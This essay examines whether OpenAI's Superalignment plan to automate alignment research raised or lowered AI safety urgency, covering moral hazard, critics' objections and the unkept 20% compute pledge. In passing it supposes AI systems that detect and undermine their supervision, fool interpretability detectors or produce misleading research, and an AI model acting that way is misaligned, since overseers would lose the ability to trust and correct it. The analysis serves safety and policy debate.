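# The case that plans to automate alignment research make AI safety more urgent

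## What automated alignment plans promise and how they could change urgency

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. It concerns the system's motives, not its competence or morals. An aligned system may be too incompetent to succeed at its task, or it may faithfully run a phishing campaign for a scammer, an example from Transformer's 2026 article *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* Superintelligence means an AI system much more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. That is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Center for AI Safety's July 2023 newsletter, *AISN 14*, describes as doing well across a wide range of cognitive tasks, as people do.

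Some AI developers plan to hand much of the research on aligning superintelligence to AI systems. The best-known plan was Superalignment, a program that OpenAI ran from July 2023 to May 2024. It aimed to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does alignment research with little human help, and then run it on a vast scale. Critics say such plans make people complacent, but one can also argue that the plans led people to treat the danger as more pressing. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as urgency and what people would have done without the plans.

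### Why give the research to AI

One reason to automate alignment research is that human supervision has limits. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard alignment technique in 2023, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, so it works only when people can judge those answers well. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), program leaders Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever wrote that humans would not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. They hoped that AI systems could help evaluate other AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check alone.

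The other reason is speed. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI accelerates capability research, which makes AI systems more able. In the other, capable AI accelerates safety research, provided that people can use it safely. If AI does the capability research while safety research still depends on humans, who are slow and scarce, the humans will run out of time. According to an estimate in Transformer, about 100 researchers worked full-time on catastrophic AI risk when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, the first of its GPT language models, and about 600 did by 2025.

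The plan looks circular because it needs an aligned AI to produce an aligned AI. When the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raised this objection in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* in July 2023, Leike replied in the comments by comparing the plan to the first compiler. Programmers wrote a minimal compiler in machine code, then used it to compile a better one. Likewise, humans would only have to align a system about as smart as themselves. Carlsmith adds that building an aligned human-level researcher is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who could build the superintelligence unaided could build the researcher first and have its help.

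Mowshowitz objected that a human-level alignment researcher is also a human-level capability researcher. Leike answered that his team was not working on those capabilities, and that automated machine-learning research would arrive with or without his team. That may well be true, but it also supports the complaint about complacency, because a developer has one less reason to slow down if the dangerous capability is coming anyway and the remedy is coming with it.

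### The moral hazard objection

Moral hazard is taking more risk because one expects protection from its consequences, and here the expected protection is a future technical fix. At its strongest the objection runs as follows:

1. Developers hold back capability work, so far as they do, partly from fear of building something they cannot align.
2. A credible plan to have AI solve alignment later reduces that fear now.
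3. The plan itself requires very capable AI, so developers can present capability work as a step towards safety.
4. Developers therefore push capabilities further than they otherwise would, before anyone knows whether the fix will work.
5. If it does not work, they stand closer to superintelligence with no means of aligning it.

Premise 3 makes the case worse than ordinary moral hazard. An insured driver may drive faster, but he does not have to drive faster to get the insurance.

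*Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a simple model of how large the effect could be. Other people do an amount S of safety work, and a lab then chooses a level of capability C. A catastrophe is worth 0 to the lab and survival is worth C + k, where k measures how much better life without the AI is than the catastrophe. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S), so each further unit of capability cuts it by the same proportion. The lab maximises its expected value, e^(−C/S) × (C + k). It builds nothing while S is below k. Above that point it chooses C = S − k, and the chance of survival is e^(k/S − 1).

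That number falls as S rises. With k = 1, raising S from 1 to 2 lowers the chance of survival from 100% to about 61%, and raising S to 4 lowers it to about 47%. This happens even though the safety work is real and the lab understands the risk perfectly. If a lab instead overestimates the field's safety work by a factor of two, the chance of survival at k = 1 and S = 2 drops to about 22%. A promise of automated alignment could easily cause this kind of error, because it can raise confidence before any of the promised research exists.

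In the model, however, the lab is holding back a great deal. One reader replied to the essay that the effect needs "meaningful restraint", and that he saw little of it in the world. A developer already going as fast as it can will not speed up because it feels safer. The essay's author largely agreed with the reader about conditions at the time, but guessed that restraint would grow as AI's potential benefits and dangers increased. He did not claim to know how large the effect is for AI.

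*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models competing, profit-seeking firms that choose between racing and pacing, which means slowing capability work so that safety can catch up. Racing is stable when the hazard is low, pacing is stable when it is high, and both are stable in between. Faster safety progress favours pacing, presumably because firms then give up less by waiting. This is the reverse of what the moral hazard objection predicts, although even very fast safety progress does not remove the racing outcome. The result also applies only to progress that actually happens, whereas a plan to automate alignment initially offers only the expectation of progress.

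Carlsmith concedes that people could use the idea of automating alignment research to justify dangerous capability work, and that they could become complacent because of it. He replies to the first concern that one should judge an idea separately from how people use it, and look for other ways to limit the misuse. This seems right as a defence of doing the research, but it leaves open how the idea affects people's sense of urgency.

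### The argument on the other side

No author appears to have fully stated the opposite argument, that plans to automate alignment research make AI safety more urgent. Its parts are scattered across separate remarks, many of them from the week of OpenAI's announcement. Writers on climate geoengineering have similarly proposed that news of scientists seriously studying ways to dim the sun might frighten people into cutting emissions. For AI, the argument consists of four claims, about legitimation, resources, deadlines and how visible it is that a solution is missing.

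Legitimation means making a concern respectable for people who had dismissed or avoided it. When a leading company states that superintelligence could cause human extinction and assigns its chief scientist to the problem, engineers who had thought the worry was science fiction see people they admire working on it and may reconsider. Nat McAleese, a member of the Superalignment team, addressed this audience when he posted a reading list for engineers with "no idea why folks are talking so seriously" about rogue AI. Legitimation has little effect if few such people remain to be persuaded, and observers disagreed about how many did. The researcher Richard Ngo thought that most of the machine-learning community did not expect misalignment to be a problem. Mowshowitz pointed to a survey in which only 4% called it "not a real problem" and 58% placed it among the most important problems or called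 it very important. Legitimation can also fail if newcomers remember only the optimism about a solution that OpenAI expressed in the same announcement.

A program also needs computing power, money and staff. Once a developer commits them, more people work on alignment and have a lasting reason to ask for more. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, for instance, had the stated purpose of bringing new people into the field. But work labelled as safety research may add little to safety, or may have been funded anyway. Oliver Habryka, a sceptic of the program, predicted that the team's work would look "pretty immediately economically useful", in which case OpenAI might have paid for it regardless. Leike answered that some of the work would be useful in that way, but that most of it probably would not. *Safetywashing* (2024) argues that people tend to count whatever a safety team releases as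 safety research, and that companies can report capability gains as safety progress when measures of safety and capability rise together. Promised resources may also never arrive, and a company can close the program, as OpenAI did.

One argument is that a deadline turns a vague worry into something a company can visibly miss. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve alignment. The commentator Liron Shapira observed that the company had exposed itself to accusations of failing its own standard when it didn't need to. But missing a deadline changes little unless it has consequences. Geoffrey Miller, a critic of OpenAI, therefore demanded a binding commitment to abandon capability research if the four years passed without a solution, and said that without such a commitment the company's safety talk was "vacuous PR". Mowshowitz said he would welcome a commitment to halt, but warned that a developer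 that must stop if it fails has a strong motive to convince itself that it has succeeded.

Visibility is the most interesting of the four claims, and I think the most fragile.

To automate alignment research, a developer has to say what a solution would consist of, attempt it, and look at the results. Outsiders can then see what is missing. This is roughly why Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares thought it very important that OpenAI had published its earlier plan to use AI to align AI, even though they rejected the plan itself. In a post that Rob Bensinger wrote up for them, they challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans too. Carlsmith similarly argues that even if automated research falls short of a solution, it can produce evidence of danger that helps motivate restraint.

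A program may appear to succeed while problems remain unsolved. Wei Dai, in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), argues that leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system while problems they can understand remain open, but may well deploy it despite problems too obscure for them to notice. Solving the understandable problems then brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the obscure ones. If Dai is right, a program that visibly fails adds to urgency, but partial success reduces it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes how a program could appear to succeed even if the AI deceives no one. Many alignment research tasks lack clear criteria, and people make systematic errors in judging them, so undetected mistakes could add up to a convincing but wrong safety assessment. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a 2026 post, warns that early successes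 might leave little margin if the method then suddenly fails.

### Four parts of urgency

Observable urgency about AI safety has four parts. People acknowledge the risk, for example in public statements. They spend computing power, money and working time on addressing it. They commit to dates or conditions. And they delay, shrink or stop capability work because of the risk. Some of these can increase without the others. A company can sign a warning, fund a safety team, announce a target date and start training a larger model, all in the same month.

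The claims about legitimation and visibility mainly concern acknowledgement, while those about resources and deadlines concern spending and commitments. The moral hazard objection concerns restraint. All four claims and the objection can therefore be true, because a program could increase acknowledgement, spending and commitments while making a developer less willing to slow down. Pointing to a new safety team does not answer a critic who says that capability work is continuing as fast as before, though the critic's point does not show that the team is worthless.

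The division is imperfect. A deadline with Miller's condition attached would be a form of restraint. Visible failure might also produce restraint if it convinced rival firms that they were in the high-hazard case of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where pacing is stable and racing is not. In the other direction, some critics in 2023 feared that researchers elsewhere would assume OpenAI was handling alignment and work on something else, which would be a loss of resources. Still, getting from the first three parts to restraint is a further step that needs its own evidence. That step matters a good deal because even Carlsmith, who wants automation to go ahead, holds that restraint remains extremely important if automation succeeds.

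### What would have happened anyway

Judging whether a program increased urgency requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. That comparison is difficult for Superalignment because two prominent public statements came first. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter that called on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its signatories included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among those who signed it.

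OpenAI announced Superalignment on 5 July, some five weeks after the second statement, on extinction risk, which its own chief executive had signed. The British government already had a £100 million taskforce on AI models, led by Ian Hogarth, who had written in the *Financial Times* that "we must slow down the race to God-like AI". Mowshowitz advised readers to consider joining the taskforce before they considered OpenAI's new team. Comparing opinion in early 2023 with opinion in 2024 would therefore attribute to Superalignment concern that existed before it and may have helped bring it about.

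Critics face the same difficulty. If OpenAI's capability work sped up after July 2023, competition alone might explain it. Effects on grants and target dates are easier to trace, because a grant recipient can say what they would have worked on otherwise, and whoever set a target date can say why they chose it. Effects on restraint are the hardest to trace, because the moral hazard objection alleges that developers did not pause when they otherwise would have, and there is no record of a pause that never happened.

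## OpenAI's 2023 admission that it had no solution for superintelligence

OpenAI's announcement of 5 July 2023 is a good test of the claims about legitimation and visibility, because Leike and Sutskever described the danger and the lack of a solution before their plan.

### The argument in the announcement

Their case, as OpenAI published it, runs roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence could arrive this decade.
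2. It could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction".
3. Current alignment techniques depend on human supervision, which will not be reliable for AI systems much smarter than people.
4. Current techniques therefore "will not scale to superintelligence", and OpenAI has no others that would.
5. So the field needs scientific and technical breakthroughs.

The admission is in step 4, where OpenAI wrote, "Currently, we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI". Mowshowitz, who gave this introduction an A+, was struck that OpenAI had written "will not scale" rather than "may not". In addition to step 3, OpenAI noted in a footnote that a model's good behaviour in training might not carry over to its use, and that a model might learn to detect and undermine its supervision.

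Someone who accepts the first four steps might also conclude that nobody should build superintelligence before the breakthroughs arrive. OpenAI did not draw that conclusion or attach any condition to its capability work. It came closest in another footnote, where it wrote that solving the problem includes convincing the machine-learning and safety communities that it has been solved. That is a demanding test because outsiders help to judge it. If OpenAI fell short of very high confidence, it hoped its findings would let everyone "plan appropriately", but it did not say what an appropriate plan would be.

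The same text is also quite optimistic. It calls alignment a "tractable machine learning problem" and points to promising preliminary experiments, better measures of progress and the chance to study many of the difficulties in existing models, so a reader could come away alarmed or reassured. Three weeks later, in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview for a podcast about existential risk from AI, the host asked Leike to recap the program for people who had not heard of it. He began with the goal of solving the problem by mid-2027, then described Sutskever's role, the computing power and the hiring. His answer suggests how easily a summary could leave out the admission and keep the goal, though the evidence is weak because his listeners probably needed no persuading about the danger.

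### The three steps

The automated alignment researcher was to be "roughly human-level", and aligning it would take three steps.

The first was a way to train a model on tasks that people find hard to judge. Part of this was AI-assisted evaluation, which researchers call scalable oversight. OpenAI had already tried it on a small scale. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu described a model that summarised books and wrote chapter summaries, so that a person who had not read the book could judge the result. Another model criticised its own answers, and people who read the criticisms found 50% more flaws on average. For tasks that nobody can check even with help, the team wanted to understand and control how a model extends what it has learned from tasks that people can supervise.

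The second step was to check the trained model by automating the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings. The third was to deliberately train misaligned models and see whether the team's methods detected the worst of them.

Mowshowitz objected to the second step because a developer who rejects every model its detectors flag is selecting for models whose faults the detectors miss. Leike answered that this depends on the amount of selection. If a team trains a new model every day and keeps whatever settings win approval from interpretability researchers, who study models' internals, it will end up with models that fool them. If the team can submit only one model a week for a pass or fail, it learns at most one bit a week about how the detectors work. That seems a good answer to gradual overfitting. It does less to address Mowshowitz's worry that developers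 can deliberately plant only the kinds of misalignment somebody has thought of, while the dangerous kind may be one nobody anticipated.

He also compared the plan to a game of telephone, in which each AI system aligns the next and errors accumulate. Leike replied that the first system need only suggest a technique. If people then use the technique to train the second system, they have aligned it themselves, and it does not inherit the first system's flaws. This works only if people can tell good suggestions from bad ones. A reader of Leike's March 2022 post on the same idea, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, had already objected that choosing proposals that look promising to human reviewers also rewards misleading ones.

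A lot depends on whether judging alignment research is much easier than doing it, as OpenAI believed. Leike had defended this belief partly by citing academic peer review, where verdicts on whether to accept a paper agreed 77% of the time. Mowshowitz thought this rate was terrible. When two verdicts on a paper differ, one of them must be wrong, so 23% disagreement means at least 11.5% of all verdicts are wrong, and this counts only errors in the decision to accept or reject. Leike replied that in chess it can be very hard to tell who is winning but is easy to tell who has won. But alignment research may have no equivalent of checkmate, at least until someone builds the superintelligence.

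### What was new

The admission was less new than it looked. Leike had written about automating alignment research throughout 2022 on his personal blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, and OpenAI published its official version of the approach that August.

| | August 2022 | July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | "Substantial risks to humanity" from unaligned AGI | Human extinction a possible outcome of superintelligence |
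| Timing | No date | Superintelligence possible this decade |
| Existing solutions | None known that scales indefinitely | None for steering or controlling superintelligence |
| New ideas | Probably not needed to build an AI system that substantially advances alignment research | Breakthroughs needed |
| Weaknesses of the plan | A list of five | A general warning that success is not guaranteed, and a footnote on assumptions that could fail |

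Ten months before its 2023 admission, OpenAI had already told the public that it had no lasting solution and that it did not expect human feedback to be enough to align AGI. The apparent reversal from "without fundamentally new alignment ideas" to "breakthroughs" is partly a change of subject, because the 2022 sentence was about building a research assistant and the 2023 one was about controlling a superintelligence. The research program changed more clearly. In 2022 OpenAI conceded that it was underinvesting in robustness and interpretability, and in 2023 it made both part of the plan.

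OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already warned of extinction in May 2023, when he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. *What experts make of OpenAI's efforts to tackle 'superintelligence'* (Capelouto, 2023) reported on the day of the July announcement that the company had previously voiced concern about superintelligence and called for an international regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The announcement added a short, plain statement that combined the warning of extinction, an arrival date within the decade and the lack of a solution, under the names of the people in charge of solving the problem.

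The 2023 announcement also omitted weaknesses that OpenAI had acknowledged in 2022. One of the five it listed then was that the least capable models able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if they were not properly aligned. In that case the plan would give little help, because OpenAI would have to solve the problem before getting the assistant that was supposed to solve it. Another was that the hardest parts of alignment might have nothing to do with designing a training signal. OpenAI had become more candid about the problem while saying less about these weaknesses in its plan, which complicates the claim that such programs make the lack of a solution visible.

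### The first reactions

Critics quickly raised a problem that OpenAI had left out. Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture, appreciated the commitment but described the plan as "build AGI in 4 years and then tell it to solve alignment." He told Reuters that the first human-level system could run amok before anyone got it to work on safety. OpenAI itself had described a very similar weakness in a 2022 publication.

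Leike replied that alignment "is not binary" and that making a roughly human-level system aligned enough to do the research is much easier than solving alignment once and for all. Leahy called this a sensible point but asked how OpenAI would make sure that the system was no more than human-level, which he thought the plan's success depended on. In his comments on Mowshowitz's article, Leike answered that language models had been moving fairly slowly through the human range, and that GPT-4 was perhaps at the level of a well-read undergraduate. He expected a period in which models would be very useful for alignment research, and thought that developers could measure progress and be ready for it.

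The question matters because Leike did not claim that his methods would work far beyond the human level. When the researcher Wei Dai asked about a known weakness of AI-assisted oversight, Leike answered that there had never been good reason to think such methods would scale indefinitely. Paul Christiano, who originated one of the approaches, agreed that they probably would not without major conceptual progress, but he saw little sign yet that this was a practical problem for modestly superhuman systems. So if development overshoots the window, the plan has no fallback in this family of methods. That seems to me a better objection than the charge of circularity.

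Oliver Habryka thought the plan did not look much better than "let's hope the AI figures it out". When Alex Lawsen asked what a post of that length could have included to reassure him, Habryka said OpenAI could have acknowledged that it would be extremely hard to tell whether the team had succeeded, and that AI could become dangerous long before it was useful for safety research. OpenAI had acknowledged a version of the second point in 2022. Habryka still considered the announcement a small positive.

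One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum used the admission to criticize OpenAI. He wrote that the sentences about extinction and "this decade" should strike readers as "among the most alarming ones ever written". He also gave an early version of the moral hazard objection, calling the need for an AGI-level researcher a "get-out-of-jail-free card" for capability work. In his view, an ethical company would stop capability research until it had solved alignment. Another commenter doubted that a system must be generally intelligent to be good at alignment research, noting that Douglas Hofstadter had once wrongly thought superhuman chess required general intelligence. A third argued that nobody can design a safe AI without experimenting on increasingly capable ones.

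Nearly everyone in these exchanges already took the danger seriously, so their reactions are poor evidence that OpenAI's announcement legitimized the concern. The prominent exception was Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who, by Mowshowitz's account, denied that AI threatens human extinction. LeCun rejected the idea that alignment can be "solved" and compared it to turbojet safety, which engineers achieve by continuous refinement. He showed no sign that OpenAI's concern had made him take the risk more seriously. Evidence that the announcement persuaded anyone would have to come from engineers who changed jobs after its recruitment appeal.

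### What publishing a plan made possible

The case for visibility is stronger, though it began with the 2022 plan. In *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, which Bensinger wrote up for them that December, Yudkowsky and Soares also asked readers to write their own criticisms of the plan before seeing theirs. Some readers did. *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan*, a long critique that cites this encouragement, took about a week and was its author's first write-up of thoughts on an alignment plan. In *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, Jeffrey Ladish anticipated Mowshowitz's objection that an AI able to do alignment research could also speed up capability research. He also noticed that OpenAI promised to document why its ideas would fail but didn't explain how it would recognise failure.

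Publishing OpenAI's plan let people criticise it, and the criticism led to at least one correction. After reading Mowshowitz's critique, Leike withdrew his claim that alignment is fundamentally a machine-learning problem, writing that it had been "too strong and I now regret it". OpenAI also added detail on robustness and interpretability in 2023, but it had identified that gap itself. Despite the objections, it kept its main strategy of a human-level AI researcher first and superintelligence later.

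Yudkowsky asked Leike how the team would know that it was failing. Leike listed progress on the parts of the research roadmap, how well GPT-5 (then OpenAI's next major model) was aligned, and how fast the technology was developing. Mowshowitz thought relying on GPT-5 as a test was potentially fatal, because a method may work on GPT-5 only because the model is too weak to get around it. Leike accepted that success there would not amount to aligning superintelligence, but argued that methods meant for a human-level researcher must first work on some weaker model. Both can be right, because failure on a weak model would be much more informative than success, though a company is likely to advertise success.

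Mowshowitz feared that OpenAI would mistake failure for success. He wrote that he would happily take a 0.1% chance of success if the other 99.9% brought common knowledge that the project had failed and many lessons in how not to align an AGI.

### Who quoted the admission later

Few examples can be traced, and most come from news organisations. In July 2023 SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI forms research team to tackle dangers of AI 'superintelligence'* (2023) included the warning of danger in an ordinary company story. DailyAI's *OpenAI plans to increase research efforts on "superintelligent" AI* (2023) quoted the sentence about having no solution and called it "quite an ominous statement from the world's leading AI company." This coverage treated the admission simply as news and reached trade press readers who may not have followed the debate about extinction.

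By May 2024, journalists were judging OpenAI against its 2023 statement. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quoted the passage on disempowerment when it reported the end of the team. Engadget's *The OpenAI team tasked with protecting humanity is no more* also contrasted the closure with the statement, citing its warning of extinction. Closing the team would have been much less embarrassing if OpenAI had never published the warning.

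These four reports and the comments from the first weeks are not a complete record of how the admission was used. Legislators, government papers or organised campaigns may also have quoted it, but nothing in these sources suggests that it changed policy.

Leike, who later left OpenAI for its rival Anthropic, repeated the substance of the admission in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026. He wrote that developers were still aligning models "on easy mode", since people could read and understand what the models produced. Once people can no longer do this, he wrote, many current methods will not work in the same way, and this harder problem is "to this day" unsolved. Yet he was more optimistic than he had ever been, because simple interventions had made recent models much better behaved. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* cited his remark that a solvable problem is not yet a solved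 one, along with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that the level of risk depends heavily on how much people try. Both pieces use the admission to argue for more safety work. Leike also warned that automated research might leave little time to learn how to align superintelligence, but he did not call for a slower pace.

### Caution and OpenAI's conduct

Some critics used the announcement to argue for restraint. Liron Shapira at first called it "awesome", while agreeing that a commitment to halt capability research was the obvious next step. Later that July he published an opinion piece in The Information titled *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*. He and the commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum probably already held their views before the admission, but it gave them a quotation from the company itself to use in their arguments.

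OpenAI changed its own conduct in one respect, by forming a team under its chief scientist and promising the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. Critics of the team's later closure say OpenAI never delivered much of that computing power. There is no sign that OpenAI delayed or reduced any capability work because it lacked a solution. Altman had written in an earlier post that if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted, OpenAI would "significantly change our plans". A reader of *Comments on OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond* took this to mean that the company was ready to stop continuous deployment if things went badly. The July announcement was an obvious occasion to specify what would count as going badly, but OpenAI did not do so.

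In a December 2022 post, partly preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism*, Leike had already written that the burden of proof is always on showing that a new system is sufficiently aligned. A company with no solution for superintelligence could not meet that burden, so the principle and the admission together imply that OpenAI should not build superintelligence yet. Mowshowitz thought the existence of a dedicated team "strongly implied" some such condition, but OpenAI never wrote it into the announcement, which made it hard to hold the company to it.

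An earlier remark by Leike suggests why he preferred automation to restraint. He wrote that once AI systems do much of the research, OpenAI can respond to inadequate alignment techniques by moving computing power from capabilities to alignment. Asking for more resources is much easier than asking colleagues to stop something they are excited about. One reader of Ladish's critique took the remark as a hint that the alignment team had little influence over the company's speed, though he did not fully believe this. If that reading was right, the admission could get the team a budget but no power to stop a project.

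## The promise of a fifth of OpenAI's compute and the end of the team

In the July 2023 announcement, OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. Compute here means time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Leike called this "the largest investment in alignment ever made" and thought it probably exceeded everything humanity had spent on alignment research until then.

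That could be true even if the amount was not large by OpenAI's standards, because the field had been so small. Still, the pledge went well beyond what observers had expected. Mowshowitz, who doubted that the research plan would work, called it "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower". He pointed out that nobody had ever applied industrial quantities of compute to alignment. He also saw a scientific reason to do so, since some methods may fail on weak models but work on stronger ones, and researchers cannot find out without access to the best models. McAleese, while recruiting for the team, told engineers that the pledge amounted to an enormous number of chips per person.

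### Whether the promise was a costly signal

Jeffrey Ladish, who had criticised OpenAI's plan in 2022, thought the pledge answered people who suspected the company was insincere. "This specific commitment of resources is a strong signal," he wrote. The pledge is what economists call a costly signal, because a company that did not care about superintelligence could easily publish a warning about it but would not give up a fifth of its compute.

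Oliver Habryka doubted that the work was more than OpenAI would have paid for anyway, and his doubt applied here too, since developers already found it hard to sell AI systems they could not steer well. Ladish agreed that the pledge would not be costly if the team did ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback under a grander name. But he doubted that it would, because he expected other teams to do that work and was unsure how useful this team's research would be in the short term.

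Leike said that most of the work would probably not pay off commercially. Habryka welcomed the intention but did not trust OpenAI enough to take Leike at his word, and expected the company's culture to pull the team towards profitable work. Mowshowitz shared that worry, though he thought it would be perverse to avoid useful research just to prove one's sincerity.

Ladish and Habryka were arguing about how OpenAI would use the compute, but neither asked whether the team would get it. In July 2023 OpenAI had only announced that it would commit the compute, and an insincere company can announce that as easily as a sincere one. If an insincere company gains B from being believed, has a probability p of being found out, and loses L if it is, it does better by making an empty promise whenever B is greater than p × L. The pledge was therefore a strong signal only if outsiders were likely to notice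 a breach and could impose a large loss on OpenAI for it.

OpenAI did gain from the pledge. An April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #16* (2026), put the potential value of the promised compute at more than a billion dollars. Leike told them that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool", and OpenAI could enjoy that benefit from the day of the announcement, before it had supplied any of the compute.

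According to the investigation, Altman had talked about endowing a prize, but in the spring of 2023 he began to argue for an in-house team instead. An endowment would have been a better signal of commitment, because a company cannot easily take back money it has given away, while its executives keep control of compute they have promised to an in-house team.

### What 20% could mean

OpenAI did not publish how much compute it had, a yearly schedule or a method of counting. The promise could have meant 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023 spread over four years, or 5% a year, but it could also have meant 20% every year, or 80% in total. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune investigation, quoted a source familiar with the team's work who said that nobody had ever told the team which reading was right. The source mentioned another possibility, in which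 OpenAI would supply 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

These readings diverge further as OpenAI's compute grows. The table assumes that OpenAI uses 100 units in the first year and that its yearly compute then triples. The tripling is an illustration, not a reported figure. Each percentage is the pledge's share of the compute OpenAI uses that year.

| Year | OpenAI's total compute | 5 units a year | 20 units a year | 1 unit a year, then 17 |
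|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Second | 300 | 1.7% | 6.7% | 0.3% |
| Third | 900 | 0.6% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| Fourth | 2,700 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| All four | 4,000 | 0.5% | 2% | 0.5% |

A fifth of everything OpenAI used over the four years would be 800 units, or 40 times the smallest reading. Some people described the pledge in roughly those terms. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", omitting the words "to date". Even McAleese, who was on the team, wrote of 20% of all OpenAI's compute. Mowshowitz noticed the difference at once. He thought OpenAI would probably have to commit more later, but he was impressed.

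A company whose compute is growing quickly gives up a much smaller share of it if it waits to deliver what it promised. In the example, seventeen units are 17% of OpenAI's compute in the first year and 0.6% in the fourth. But the researchers had four years to solve the problem, and compute that arrives in the last year leaves them little time to run experiments and learn from the results.

The pledge also would not have restrained capability work, even if OpenAI had kept it in full. Spending 5 units a year on the pledge would have left OpenAI 95 units for everything else in the first year and 2,695 in the fourth. A promise of a fixed share of all future compute would at least have made safety research grow with the rest of the company.

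OpenAI was also unclear about who would receive the compute. In the summary that opened its announcement, it introduced the new team and immediately dedicated the 20% to "this effort". Further down, it assigned the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. So OpenAI did not reserve the whole amount for Leike and Sutskever's group. But it did specify the problem the compute was for, and it said the group's work was in addition to existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer.

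### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers who needed more between reviews could ask for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute. Management routinely refused the team's requests. According to these sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

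The shortfall from 20% proves less than it seems to, because the team existed for only about ten months. At 5 units a year, a company on schedule would have delivered about 4 of the 20 units by then, or 4% of the original 100. The refusals are stronger evidence that OpenAI didn't take its promise seriously, since a company that did would presumably have granted these requests to catch up when it had chips to spare. Kahn's sources do not establish how often it had them.

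In the passages Mowshowitz quotes from The New Yorker's investigation, four people who worked on the team or closely with it put its actual resources at between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. In the example above, that is 1 to 2 units in the first year, while an even schedule requires 5. For the team to receive 5 units that year, OpenAI's total would have had to reach 250 units at a 2% share, or 500 at a 1% share. A fast-growing company might conceivably reach 250, but 500 is hard to believe.

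OpenAI therefore probably fell behind under the 5-unit reading of its promise, and certainly did under the 20-unit reading. But if it planned to supply most of the compute in the fourth year, it had not yet broken the promise.

Percentages may also overstate what OpenAI gave the team, because chips differ in quality. One researcher told The New Yorker that most of the team's compute was on the company's oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

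Nearly all of this comes from unnamed sources, and some may have spoken to both Kahn and The New Yorker, so there may be fewer than ten independent sources. But Leike complained about compute under his own name, and no one at OpenAI appears to have published a figure that contradicts the unnamed sources.

Five of Kahn's sources said the team's compute shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman with Sutskever's vote and the staff rebelled until Altman returned. Sutskever said he regretted his part in the firing, left the board and never came back to work. His absence left the team without anyone who had enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source disputed this account, saying the team had been short of compute from the start.

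If the boardroom fight caused the compute shortage, the program was unlucky, and a similar one at a calmer company might get what it was promised. An earlier shortage would suggest that OpenAI had promised more compute than it was ever prepared to supply. The New Yorker's account supports the second explanation, since Murati reportedly told Leike to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. Both explanations could be true, because a team that was short of compute from the beginning could easily have ended up with even less without Sutskever.

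The program may still have drawn resources to alignment. Kahn's sources did not say how much compute OpenAI's alignment researchers had before July 2023, and even 1% or 2% may have been an increase.

In December 2023 the team did publish experiments in which a less powerful AI model controlled a more powerful one. Mowshowitz had written in July that this would be his first step if he were pursuing such a plan. But one of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

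### The closure in May 2024

Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. Kahn reports that OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work in the company. The four-year program had run for less than a year.

Leike explained his departure in posts on X. He wrote that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, he said, sometimes struggling for compute and finding the research harder and harder to do. In 2023, Mowshowitz had advised anyone thinking of joining the team to be ready to take a stand and, if necessary, to quit.

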